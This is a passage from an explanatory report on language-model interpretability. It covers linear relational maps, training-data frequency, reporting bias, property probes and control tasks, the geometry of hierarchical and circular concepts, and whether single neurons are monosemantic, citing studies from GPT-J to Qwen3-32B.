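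The dog gets 1.5 for "fur" and −0.5 for "scales". A snake with the activation (2, 0, 0) gets 0 for "fur" and 1 for "scales". The same map gives the right answer for both because it uses the "furry" direction and nothing specific to dogs or snakes.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. The faithfulness score is the share of new subjects for which the map predicts the same word as the full model. To measure causality, they used the map in reverse to calculate how the vector for "Miles Davis" would have to change for the answer to be "guitar", then made that change inside the model and checked whether it predicted "guitar".

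They tested 47 relations on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. For 48% of the relations, a linear map matched the model's predictions for most subjects. For the relation between companies and their chief executives, no linear method matched more than 6% of the predictions, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. A model can therefore recall facts even when no single linear map works for the whole relation. The maps also worked much worse on the subjects' embeddings than on vectors from later layers, so the early layers must add much of the information that the maps use.

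### Counting facts in real text

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied why only some relations have good maps. They used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public, and 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, with about 10,000 subjects and objects. Across about two trillion tokens, they counted how often each subject occurred in the same training sequence as its object. For GPT-J, they used counts from its training collection, the Pile.

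The average count for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score of its map (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects. Maps were consistently good, with average causality scores above 0.9, once subjects and objects had occurred together often enough:

| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
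| OLMo, 7 billion weights | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | about 2,000 |
| OLMo, 1 billion weights | about 4,000 |

Merullo and colleagues also examined OLMo checkpoints taken between 41 billion and two trillion tokens into training. Even in the earliest checkpoint, a relation that had passed the threshold was very likely to have a good map, so the link with frequency isn't just a result of later checkpoints being better in general. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps. Each count is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so the figures don't mean that a model needs to see "dog" and "fur" together 1,000 times.

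At the other extreme, the names of a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the map's causality score was only 44%.

Merullo and colleagues also used the link in reverse, training a statistical model to estimate how often a word appears in the training text from how well the maps work for it. They fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, where its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency for 65% of words. The figure was 42% for estimates based on GPT-J's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to the answers, and 31% for always guessing the average. If a company releases a model's weights but not its training text, this method could give outsiders a rough idea of what the text contained.

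Individual estimates can be far off, though. The method estimated about 3.0 million occurrences of "Australia", and the true number was 3.6 million. For "Princess Diana", which occurred 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

### Does frequency cause the linear map?

The causality score measures whether changing the subject's vector changes the prediction, not whether the frequency of the facts caused the map to form. To test the effect of frequency, researchers would have to pretrain otherwise identical models on altered text, for example with a relation's facts appearing 100 times in one version and 10,000 times in another. Merullo and colleagues didn't do this because of the cost, and they say they can't make causal claims.

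Allen-Zhu and Li did change the text, on a small scale, and their results suggest that varied wording matters as well as frequency. Training on the same biography 1,350 times didn't achieve what training on five differently worded biographies did. In real text, a fact that appears a thousand times usually appears in many different sentences, so a count can't separate the effect of repetition from that of variety. A raw count also doesn't correct for co-occurrence expected by chance, as PMI does.

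Another possibility is that a map works when the model already strongly associates the answer with the subject. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, using 28 relations and OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family. They put each subject into the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for" and used averaged Jacobians to translate the subject's vector into a ranking of words. They then checked how high the model's answer for a given relation ranked. This procedure uses no information about the relation, but its score correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's map. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

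The number of times the subject and object occurred together in the training text had a weaker correlation, 0.46, and the frequency of the object alone had a correlation of 0.57. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, because the relations, the score and the type of correlation differ. Still, they suggest that frequency explains only part of the variation.

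The idea fits the highest and lowest results. The map for capital cities agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the map for people's fathers agreed 7.5% of the time. Paris is one of the first things to come to mind about France, but few people are known for who their father is. Frequency could also explain the difference, since a model is more likely to associate France with Paris if its training text often mentions them together. Rohweder and colleagues didn't alter the training text either, so their result can't show what makes an association strong.

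Their results also show a weakness in how all these studies score the maps. The studies check only the first token of the answer, and when OLMo 3 was asked where 91 people studied, that token was "University" for 54 of them. A map can match that token without containing any information about which university the person attended.

### What people don't write down

According to Goodfire, concepts in neural networks arise from the structure of the world as the training data reflects it. But text reflects what people find worth mentioning, which researchers call reporting bias. People seldom write that a dog has four legs or that a sheep is white, because readers already know this, but they do mention a three-legged dog or a black sheep.

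Reproducing the bias lowers a model's pretraining loss. Suppose 95% of sheep are white, but when writers mention a sheep's colour, they call it black 70% of the time and white 30% of the time. A model that predicts "black" with probability 0.7 and "white" with probability 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that uses the true shares of 0.05 and 0.95 instead has an average loss of 2.11.

*The World of an Octopus* (2021) compares the colours language models gave for objects with the colours people see and the colours texts mention. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the texts than with human judgements. On average, the models amplified the texts' reporting bias by 5.23% for objects with a single typical colour and by 6.26% for objects that come in a few colours, so they were further from human judgements than the texts were. For objects that can be any colour, the models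 reduced the bias by 0.21%.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked GPT-3 and PaLM, a large model from Google, the same type of question. These models were significantly better than smaller ones at naming an object's typical colour, and their answers were closer to people's. The researchers conclude that very large models can overcome some reporting biases without training on images. But both colour studies examined only the models' answers, so a small model that answers "black" might still have a feature for the usual colour of sheep that has too little influence on the output to change the answer.

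A model can overcome the bias by using indirect evidence. A text may never say that sheep are white, but it may compare clouds to sheep or describe a flock as hard to see in the snow. The circle of months that Karkada and colleagues studied also didn't depend on direct evidence.

Indirect evidence also makes it harder to count how often a text supports a common-sense property. Merullo and colleagues tested eight such relations, including a fruit's outside colour, and the correlation between co-occurrence and causality score fell to 0.42. They suspect that the counts miss much of the relevant text. For example, a sentence about brushing a dog after a muddy walk is evidence that dogs have fur, but a search for "dog" and "fur" wouldn't find it.

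## Probing trained models for known concepts

Reporting bias also affects property norms, the lists that psychologists compile by asking people what is true of a thing. Ken McRae and colleagues published a widely used set in 2005. The later CSLB norms contain properties that 123 people gave for 638 everyday concepts. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) point out in *COMPS* that "can breathe" appears for only 6 of the 152 animals in the CSLB norms. Anyone who treated the missing entries as false would mark a model wrong for saying that dogs breathe. Misra and colleagues used an extended version, in which researchers had filled such gaps by hand for 521 concepts and 3,645 properties.

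With a list like this, researchers can look for known concepts in two places: the model's predictions and its activations.

### Which animals can bark

COMPS tests predictions. For each property, Misra and colleagues paired a concept that has it with one that doesn't, such as a zebra and a horse for "has striped patterns". They then checked whether the model gives the property a higher probability after the right concept:

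$$\log p(\text{has striped patterns} \mid \text{A zebra}) > \log p(\text{has striped patterns} \mid \text{A horse})$$

The phrase is the same on both sides, so how common it is doesn't matter. A model that guesses would be right half the time.

The researchers used four methods to choose the wrong concept for each pair. For the zebra, they chose the horse because it is close in WordNet, the deer because it shares many listed properties, the giraffe because it occurs in similar contexts, and the bat at random. They tested 22 models, the largest of which was GPT-J, on the resulting 49,280 pairs. Even the worst model was right on 71% of the random pairs, while the best result on similar pairs was 76%. GPT-J got all four comparisons right in 53% of cases, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The models were usually right that a bear breathes and a bottle doesn't, but they were much less reliable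 about whether a walrus or a shark is a mammal.

People also apply what they know about dogs to a kind of dog they have never heard of. To test this, Misra and colleagues introduced animals with made-up names:

| Test | Example of a correct sentence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| familiar animal | A dog can bark. | 67.1% |
| new kind of animal | A wug is a dog. Therefore, a wug can bark. | 68.9% |
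| distraction first | A dax is a cat. A wug is a dog. Therefore, a wug can bark. | 59.2% |
| distraction in between | A wug is a dog. A dax is a cat. Therefore, a wug can bark. | 47.2% |

In the last two tests, the model had to prefer the correct sentence to one ending in "a dax can bark".

Some of the apparent inheritance in the second row is accidental. When a model had wrongly preferred another animal in the first test, it had no correct knowledge to apply to the wug, yet it still gave the right answer about the wug 41.3% of the time.

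The last row shows a systematic error in models that read from left to right. They tended to assign the property to whichever made-up animal came last, and larger models did so more often. GPT-J was right only about 24% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, even on properties it had assigned correctly in the first test. The largest version of GPT-3 also scored below 50% on a small sample of these items.

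This failure is better evidence of trouble keeping track of names than of missing knowledge about dogs. A model could have a good feature for "barks" and still attach it to the wrong made-up word. Misra and colleagues also gave the models no instructions or examples, and they didn't test how easily the same sentences distract people. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores don't show what current models can do.

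### Training a probe

A model's predictions can show that it distinguishes dogs from cats but not how it represents the difference. To study the representation, researchers train a probe on the model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s through a series of papers in which researchers tested whether activations contain information such as syntactic categories or sentence length.

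A probe for "has fur" takes four steps:

1. Collect words for things with and without fur, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Run the model on sentences that contain the words, and record the activation $h$ at each word in one chosen layer.
3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the formula below gives a high probability for furry things and a low one for the rest. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
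4. Apply the formula to the words set aside.

$$p(\text{fur} \mid h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function from word2vec's loss that turns any number into a probability. The three entries in the earlier activations are the strengths of "animal", "furry" and "barks". With $w = (0, 4, 0)$ and $b = -3$, the dog at (2, 1.5, 1) gets 6 − 3 = 3, which is a probability of 0.95. A snake at (2, 0, 0) gets −3, or 0.05. Suppose the test words include an otter at (2, 1.2, 0) that wasn't in the probe's training data. It gets 1.8, or 0.86.

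Researchers usually train a probe on every layer to find where the property is easiest to read. They should test each probe on new words, not just new sentences. Otherwise, a probe meant to detect fur could learn to recognise the word "spaniel" and label it correctly in new sentences without detecting fur.

### When the probe does the learning

The main objection to probing is that the probe itself may learn the task. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always reproduce any labels for up to 4,097 words, including labels chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on the training words is therefore no evidence that the model represents fur.

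In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. The researcher gives each word a fixed random label, such as 1 for "spaniel" and 0 for "terrier", and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels in new sentences. Because the labels are unrelated to the words' meanings, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

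Suppose one probe scores 95% on fur and 90% on the random labels. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so it could have reached most of its accuracy on fur by memorising. A simpler probe that scores 92% on fur and 60% on the random labels is better evidence that the model represents fur. This is a reason to prefer linear probes, which have less capacity for memorising than probes with several layers.

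Control tasks guard against probes that memorise, but a selective probe may still detect a different property than the one it is named after. Misra and colleagues point out that in the property norms, being an animal, breathing and growing apply to exactly the same concepts. Probes for these three properties would have identical training labels and give identical results, even if the model encoded a lot of information about one property and none about another.

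A probe can also construct a property that the model never computes. If a model has directions for "mammal" and "lives in the sea", a linear probe can predict "has fur" quite well by subtracting the second from the first, even if the model itself never combines them.

### Reading a hierarchy from the middle layers

Testing on a part of the hierarchy that training didn't cover is harder than testing on new words. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues ran this harder test in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their hierarchies covered organisms, people, organisations, research topics and places. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

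Their method builds on the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues described earlier. A map for "is part of" takes the vector at "Osaka" to the vector for "Japan". When run backwards, the map takes "Japan" to a direction that things in Japan should share. The researchers calculated this direction for each possible parent and assigned each new item to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the item's vector. The reversed map takes only the parent's vector as input, so it can produce a direction for a parent that never appeared in training.

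They compared this with an ordinary linear probe and with simply averaging the vectors of known members. The probe can't predict parents it has never seen, so they allowed it to train on some of the test data. They also tested whether the directions affect predictions, by subtracting the direction for the true parent, adding the one for another parent, and checking whether the model now favoured the other. For organisms in Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

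| Method | Correct parent | Prediction changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| averaging | 44% | 18% |
| linear probe | 55% | 28% |
| linear map run backwards | 72% | 57% |

The map recovered the hierarchy more accurately than the probe despite the probe's advantage, and its directions changed twice as many predictions. A direction that separates two groups well evidently does not always have the most effect on the model's output. The same gap between recovering the hierarchy and changing predictions appears across models. On items that all four models answered correctly, the map found the right parent for 80% of organisms in Qwen3 14B, the largest model, but its directions changed only 12% of that model's predictions.

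Some mistakes were reasonable. Llama's vector for "dolphin" correctly matched "Cetacea", the group of whales and dolphins, but at the next level it matched "fish" instead of "mammal". The scores are somewhat inflated because Sakata and colleagues kept only items that a model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, and chose settings for each model that gave high scores.

The directions for one domain lay in a subspace of about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the several thousand in the models' activations. Different domains used different subspaces, but the directions were arranged similarly within them. For example, the hierarchy of athletes had much the same shape as the hierarchy of animals.

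### The linear representation hypothesis, stated exactly

Probes and steps such as "puppy minus dog" both rely on concepts having directions. The claim that concepts have directions is called the linear representation hypothesis, and researchers have used that name for at least three different ideas: that pairs of words related in the same way always differ by the same vector, that a linear probe can read a concept, and that adding a vector makes the model express a concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the third idea.

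Let $f$ be the final vector from which the model predicts the next token. A vector $c_W$ represents the concept $W$ if, for every $f$ and every positive number $\alpha$,

$$P(W \mid f+\alpha c_W) > P(W \mid f) \quad\text{and}\quad P(Z \mid f+\alpha c_W) = P(Z \mid f)$$

The first condition requires that adding the vector makes the concept more likely. The second requires that it does not affect certain other concepts $Z$, which include finer distinctions within $W$ and every concept that can vary independently of $W$. For example, the language of a text can vary independently of whether the text is about an animal, so adding the "animal" vector should not affect the language. It should also make animals in general more likely without favouring dogs over robins, since otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

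An earlier version of the definition covered only concepts with natural pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen" for sex. "Animal" has no such pairs, because "dog" has no non-animal counterpart. The newer definition covers "animal" by treating it as either present or absent.

This definition treats a concept as a property of the word the model is about to produce, which is narrower than a property of the input. After "The dog wagged its", for example, the text is about an animal, but the next word should be "tail". Evidence about these vectors therefore applies most directly to the output step, and Park and colleagues say the geometry of the inner layers remains an open question.

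### Why a hierarchy should contain right angles

The softmax formula from the theory section turns the definition into geometry. If $g(y)$ is the vector of token $y$, adding $\alpha c_W$ to the final vector changes the log odds of "dog" over "cat" by

$$\alpha\, c_W\cdot\big(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat})\big)$$

The difference between the "dog" and "cat" vectors must have a dot product of zero with the "animal" vector, so "dog" and "cat" must have the same dot product with it. All other animals must share that value. All non-animals must also share one value, and we can choose the origin so that this value is zero.

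Suppose that the vectors of "dog", "cat" and "mortgage" are (2, 2), (2, −2) and (0, 0), and that "animal" is (2, 0). Adding "animal" raises the scores of "dog" and "cat" by 4 each and leaves "mortgage" where it was. The vector for the concept "dog" is (2, 2), which raises the score of "dog" by 8 and the other two by nothing. The step from "animal" to "dog" is

$$(2,\ 2)-(2,\ 0) = (0,\ 2)$$

which is perpendicular to "animal", since 2×0 + 0×2 = 0. The step contains only what distinguishes dogs from other animals. If it also contained some of the "animal" direction, then moving along "animal" would change the odds between dogs and cats.

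Every dog is an animal, so the vector for "dog", (2, 2), includes the vector for "animal", (2, 0), and the angle between them is 45° rather than 90°. In a deeper hierarchy, each level adds another perpendicular step, from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "dog".

The angles between vectors, however, depend on the choice of coordinates, which the model's predictions don't determine. Doubling the first coordinate of every token's vector and halving the first coordinate of every final vector would leave all the scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. But the token vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which aren't. Park and colleagues choose coordinates by whitening the token vectors, which means shifting and rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction over the whole vocabulary. In an earlier paper, they argued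 for this choice because it makes the vectors of independent concepts perpendicular.

### Nearly a thousand concepts from WordNet

Park and colleagues looked for these vectors in Gemma 2B and repeated the analysis on LLaMA-3 8B, with largely similar results. They took their concepts from WordNet and assigned each one all the words below it in the tree, so "dog" counts as both a mammal and an animal. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, a threshold that favours broad concepts.

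For each concept, the researchers estimated a vector from 70% of its words and then measured the other 30% along it. The theory predicts a value of 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The held-out words came out near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vocabulary, giving each word the vector of some other word, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The shuffling works much like a control task, because it keeps the word lists and the estimation method but removes the meaning.

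They also added vectors for contrasts between concepts to see how the odds changed:

| Added vector | Change in log odds for that contrast | Change for a finer contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant → animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal → reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid → solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal → food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist → contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete → player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the theory's prediction, but the spread around them is considerable. A change of 1.22 in the log odds multiplies the odds by 3.4, so adding "animal" can noticeably favour one particular mammal over one particular reptile, or the reverse, whereas under the theory the odds shouldn't change for any pair. The change in log odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so it doesn't depend on any text. The figures therefore describe the output matrix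 well, but they don't test what the model does when it reads and continues a passage.

Park and colleagues then measured the angle between each parent's vector and the step from the parent to the child. The cosine was close to zero throughout the hierarchy, as the theory predicts. Concepts with a common parent, such as "mammal" and "bird", had similar vectors. Park and colleagues attribute this similarity to the "animal" component in both.

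### Right angles from nonsense

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what the right angles mean. This critique of an earlier version of the WordNet study applied the same code to nonsense categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots looked much the same as those for animals. They also looked the same when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained token vectors.

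A case with six words shows how this can happen. Suppose "dog", "cat", "robin", "mortgage", "poem" and "football" each have their own perpendicular direction in six dimensions. The vector for "animal" is then (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and the vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The step from "animal" to "dog" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "animal" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. A made-up category of "dog", "mortgage" and "poem" gives the same calculation with the coordinates in a different order, so the step from that category to "dog" is also perpendicular to the category's vector. The right angle appears because every member of the smaller category also belongs to the larger one.

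Whitening pushes the token vectors of a real vocabulary towards being perpendicular. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular, but random vectors in that many dimensions are typically close to it, with cosines of only about 0.02. According to the critique, the right angles are therefore a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimensions.

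It makes the same argument about another of Park and colleagues' results. They represent a choice between several options as a shape with one corner per option, so four options, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form a tetrahedron. But nearly any four vectors in a high-dimensional space form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the nonsense categories did too. The shape is a convenient way to describe such a concept, but finding one is not evidence of anything the model learned.

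Park and colleagues largely answered this objection for the right angles with a control in the 2025 version of their WordNet study. They estimated each concept's vector from a separately drawn random 70% of its words, so the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". The right angles remained with the real vocabulary but disappeared with the shuffled one, where the cosines fell to around −0.2.

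High dimensions can't produce the right angles on their own, because the measurement uses the step from the parent vector to the child vector. If the two are unrelated, say (1, 0) and (0, 5), they are perpendicular, but the step between them is (−1, 5). Its cosine with the parent is −0.2, because the step subtracts the parent. A cosine near zero requires the child's vector to contain the parent's in full. The hierarchy in Gemma's token vectors is therefore real, although the critique is right that the plots and the tetrahedra prove little.

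Park and colleagues derive the right angles from the requirement that a concept vector change one thing at a time. Nava and Wyart constructed word vectors using only their fitted curve for how co-occurrence falls with distance in WordNet, and applied the same measurement. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular to the parents, though not exactly, even without noise in the data. A model that only learns word statistics would therefore have approximately this geometry, whether or not it needs to control "animal" and "dog" separately. The right angles are good evidence that Gemma's output vectors reflect the hierarchy, but weak evidence about how the model uses it.

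### Circles and curves

A single direction suits "animal", which is either true of a word or not, but it doesn't suit the days of the week. If the days were placed in order along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, even though they are only one day apart.

An essay by Goodfire collects findings of loops and curves in language models. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that days of the week and months form circles. Years in history form a smooth open curve. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues found a curve for position in a line of text, measured in characters, which a model can use to predict the next line break when lines have a fixed width. Goodfire also found a curve for rhymes with "-ore", which runs from perfect rhymes such as "door" through near-rhymes such as "car" to poor ones such as "wire".

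The months form a circle because the season affects many other words, as the theory section explained. For the days, put Monday at (1, 0) and space the other six evenly around the circle:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
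| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Choosing another direction only changes which days are hard to tell apart, and no direction puts all seven in their cyclic order. The model needs both coordinates to represent the day of the week.

Probes might not reveal this. The dot product with (1, 0) is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for every other day, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects Monday perfectly. Six more probes would detect the other days. A researcher who trained only these seven probes could conclude that the model has seven separate features, each with its own direction, and miss that the days are in order. Sparse autoencoders also describe activations by directions, and they can break a curve into many pieces.

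Years lie on a curve, even though they have a natural order and don't repeat. The next layer can therefore pick out the 1960s with a dot product that is highest for that decade, just as the dot product with (1, 0) is highest for Monday. Along a straight line, a dot product can only keep rising or keep falling, so it couldn't separate the 1960s from the decades on either side. A curve has this advantage for any quantity where particular values matter, including the position near the end of a line of text where a break is due.

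### Whether circles refute the hypothesis

The answer depends on the version of the hypothesis. In the simplest version, which the earlier worked examples used, a model represents each feature as a single direction and adds the features together. The circle of days is a counterexample to this version if the day of the week counts as one feature.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use a broader version, the multi-dimensional linear representation hypothesis. It gives each feature a small space of its own, which may have more than one dimension:

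$$x = \sum_i S_i f_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $f_i$ is a short list of numbers that describes the state of feature $i$, and the columns of the matrix $S_i$ are the directions that feature $i$ uses. For "is about a dog", $f_i$ is a single number. For the day of the week, it is a pair of numbers on a circle. If the first of three dimensions belongs to "dog" and the other two to the day, a text about a dog on a Tuesday could have the activation

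$$2\,(1,0,0) + 0.62\,(0,1,0) + 0.78\,(0,0,1) = (2,\ 0.62,\ 0.78)$$

The two features are still added together, and neither affects how the model represents the other. Circles and curves are compatible with this version of the hypothesis, so they refute only the one-dimensional version. Goodfire notes that "linear" has several principled definitions and that some allow curved geometry.

The broader version is harder to refute, but this is also a weakness. If a feature could have any number of dimensions, the entire activation could count as a single feature with 4,096 dimensions, and the formula would be true of every model. The hypothesis is a substantive claim only if most features need few dimensions and only a few are active at once. Michaud and colleagues assume that each feature is absent from most inputs, and they acknowledge that real features overlap more than their calculations allow.

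Evidence against the broader version would have to show that features don't combine by addition, and a circle in a transformer doesn't show this. For example, the circle for days of the week might have a different shape in texts about dogs, or later layers might need to work out one feature before they can read another. Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, can learn to store sequences non-linearly.

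## Single neurons: do they stand for one thing?

A probe for "has fur" can use thousands of numbers. If a model had one neuron for fur, researchers could read the feature from a single number and wouldn't need a probe.

We have some reason to expect a single feed-forward neuron to stand for one thing. Each neuron applies its own rule, such as setting negative totals to zero, and mixing the neurons' totals before this step would change the result. Training is therefore more likely to line features up with neurons. The individual coordinates of the residual stream needn't mean anything, because one can rotate the stream without changing what the model does, as explained earlier. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one thing and polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

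### Dog heads, cats and cars

Much of the early evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced how it recognises a dog's head. Some of its neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, and the two groups suppress each other. A neuron in a later layer has positive weights on both groups, so it detects dog heads facing either way. For example, if both weights are 1 and the two groups' activations are (3, 0) for a left-facing head and (0, 3) for a right-facing one, the later neuron's total is 3 in both cases.

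This circuit is easy to follow because every neuron in it has a clear meaning. But the same model also has a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, and saw whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron wasn't responding to something cats and cars have in common.

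*Zoom In* favoured superposition as the explanation for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same picture, so a network that put both on one neuron would rarely make an error. On this account the pairing is arbitrary, because any two things that rarely occur together would work as well. *Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that otherwise detected dogs, as if the network had stored it there for later layers to recover.

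If each neuron responded to an arbitrary mix of concepts, neurons would be a poor place to look for features. A researcher who found that a neuron responds to cats would learn nothing about what else it responds to, and however many concepts they tested, they couldn't rule out another.

### The first counts in language models

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to detect more than 100 properties in models with up to 6.9 billion weights. To test how many neurons a probe needs, they limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a property of the context, such as the text being in French. The early layers mostly represented features as combinations of polysemantic neurons.

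*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, where a first-layer neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Such neurons have at least one clear function, but a test on French and English text can't show whether a "French" neuron also responds to, say, recipes.

OpenAI tried a more open-ended method in 2023, in a project that Cammarata started. GPT-4 received passages of text marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the explanation alone. The explanation's score measured how closely these predictions followed the real activations.

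The researchers applied this method to the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 5,200 of them (1.7%) had an explanation that accounted for roughly half or more of the variation in their activation. This fits the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but GPT-4 may also have missed good explanations.

### A V-shape instead of a cat and a car

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he and others misread this evidence. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

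He returned to the pictures that activate 4e:55 and saw a V-shape in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. This description also fits images unrelated to cats or cars. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron responds to fox faces and pool tables but not to dobermann faces or snail shells. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it.

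The new cases are better evidence for the V-shape than the cats and cars are, because a neuron that mixed "cat" and "car" arbitrarily wouldn't be expected to respond to a pool table. But they don't show that the neuron detects only the V-shape. Cat legs are less obviously V-shaped, and a pure V detector should respond as strongly to a drawn V as to a cat. In a revision of 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V-shape is what they have in common.

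He also rejects the earlier interpretation of the circuit that spread a car feature over dog neurons. If the network had stored the feature in a particular combination of those neurons, some later neuron would have to respond to that combination, and he reports that none does. He says he knows of no other published circuit like it.

He argues that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. A neuron for "dog" could similarly come to respond to "leash" and then to other things people hold on a strap.

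Superposition and recursive generalisation both produce neurons that respond to several things, but the things that share a neuron are arbitrary only under superposition. The two also predict different results in smaller networks. Under superposition, a network that runs short of neurons should combine unrelated things in the same neuron. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 that differed in size by up to 300 times, and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories instead. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

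He and his colleagues could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1, which he blames on its architecture. After he added later improvements to the design, without changing the model's size or training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. If he is right about the cause, neurons can be hard to interpret for reasons other than a network having too few of them for its features. But this result comes from an image model, and text may contain many more features than photographs sorted into a fixed set of categories.

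### The two poles of a neuron

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The neurons described at the start of this report couldn't be negative, but many current models use a design that multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, $g$ and $u$:

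$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\times u, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(g) = g\,\sigma(g)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the function used earlier in the probe. The first factor is a gate. When $g$ is strongly negative, the gate is nearly zero and so is the activation. When $g$ is 2, the gate is 1.76, and the sign of the activation depends on $u$. If $u$ is 1.5, the activation is 2.64, and if $u$ is −1.5, it is −2.64. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations push the stream in opposite directions.

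Suppose a neuron is strongly positive for dog breeds and strongly negative for tax law. Each pole has one main job, but the two jobs are unrelated. So the 90% figure doesn't mean that 90% of neurons stand for one thing. If the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be unrelated.

### Why 1.7% and 70% aren't comparable

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. In a random sample of 500 neurons, he reckons that about 70% have just one main meaning. The model hasn't changed, so it is tempting to conclude that the interpretable share rose from 1.7% to 70%. But the two figures measure different things:

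| Figure | Model | What the researchers counted | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | all 307,200 neurons | an explanation accounts for about half the variation in activation |
| about 70% | GPT-2 XL | a sample of 500 neurons | one main meaning |
| about 90% | Qwen3-32B | poles | one main job, with offshoots allowed |

The sample of 500 neurons is large enough that chance would move the result by only about 4 percentage points either way, which is far less than the effect of the criteria.

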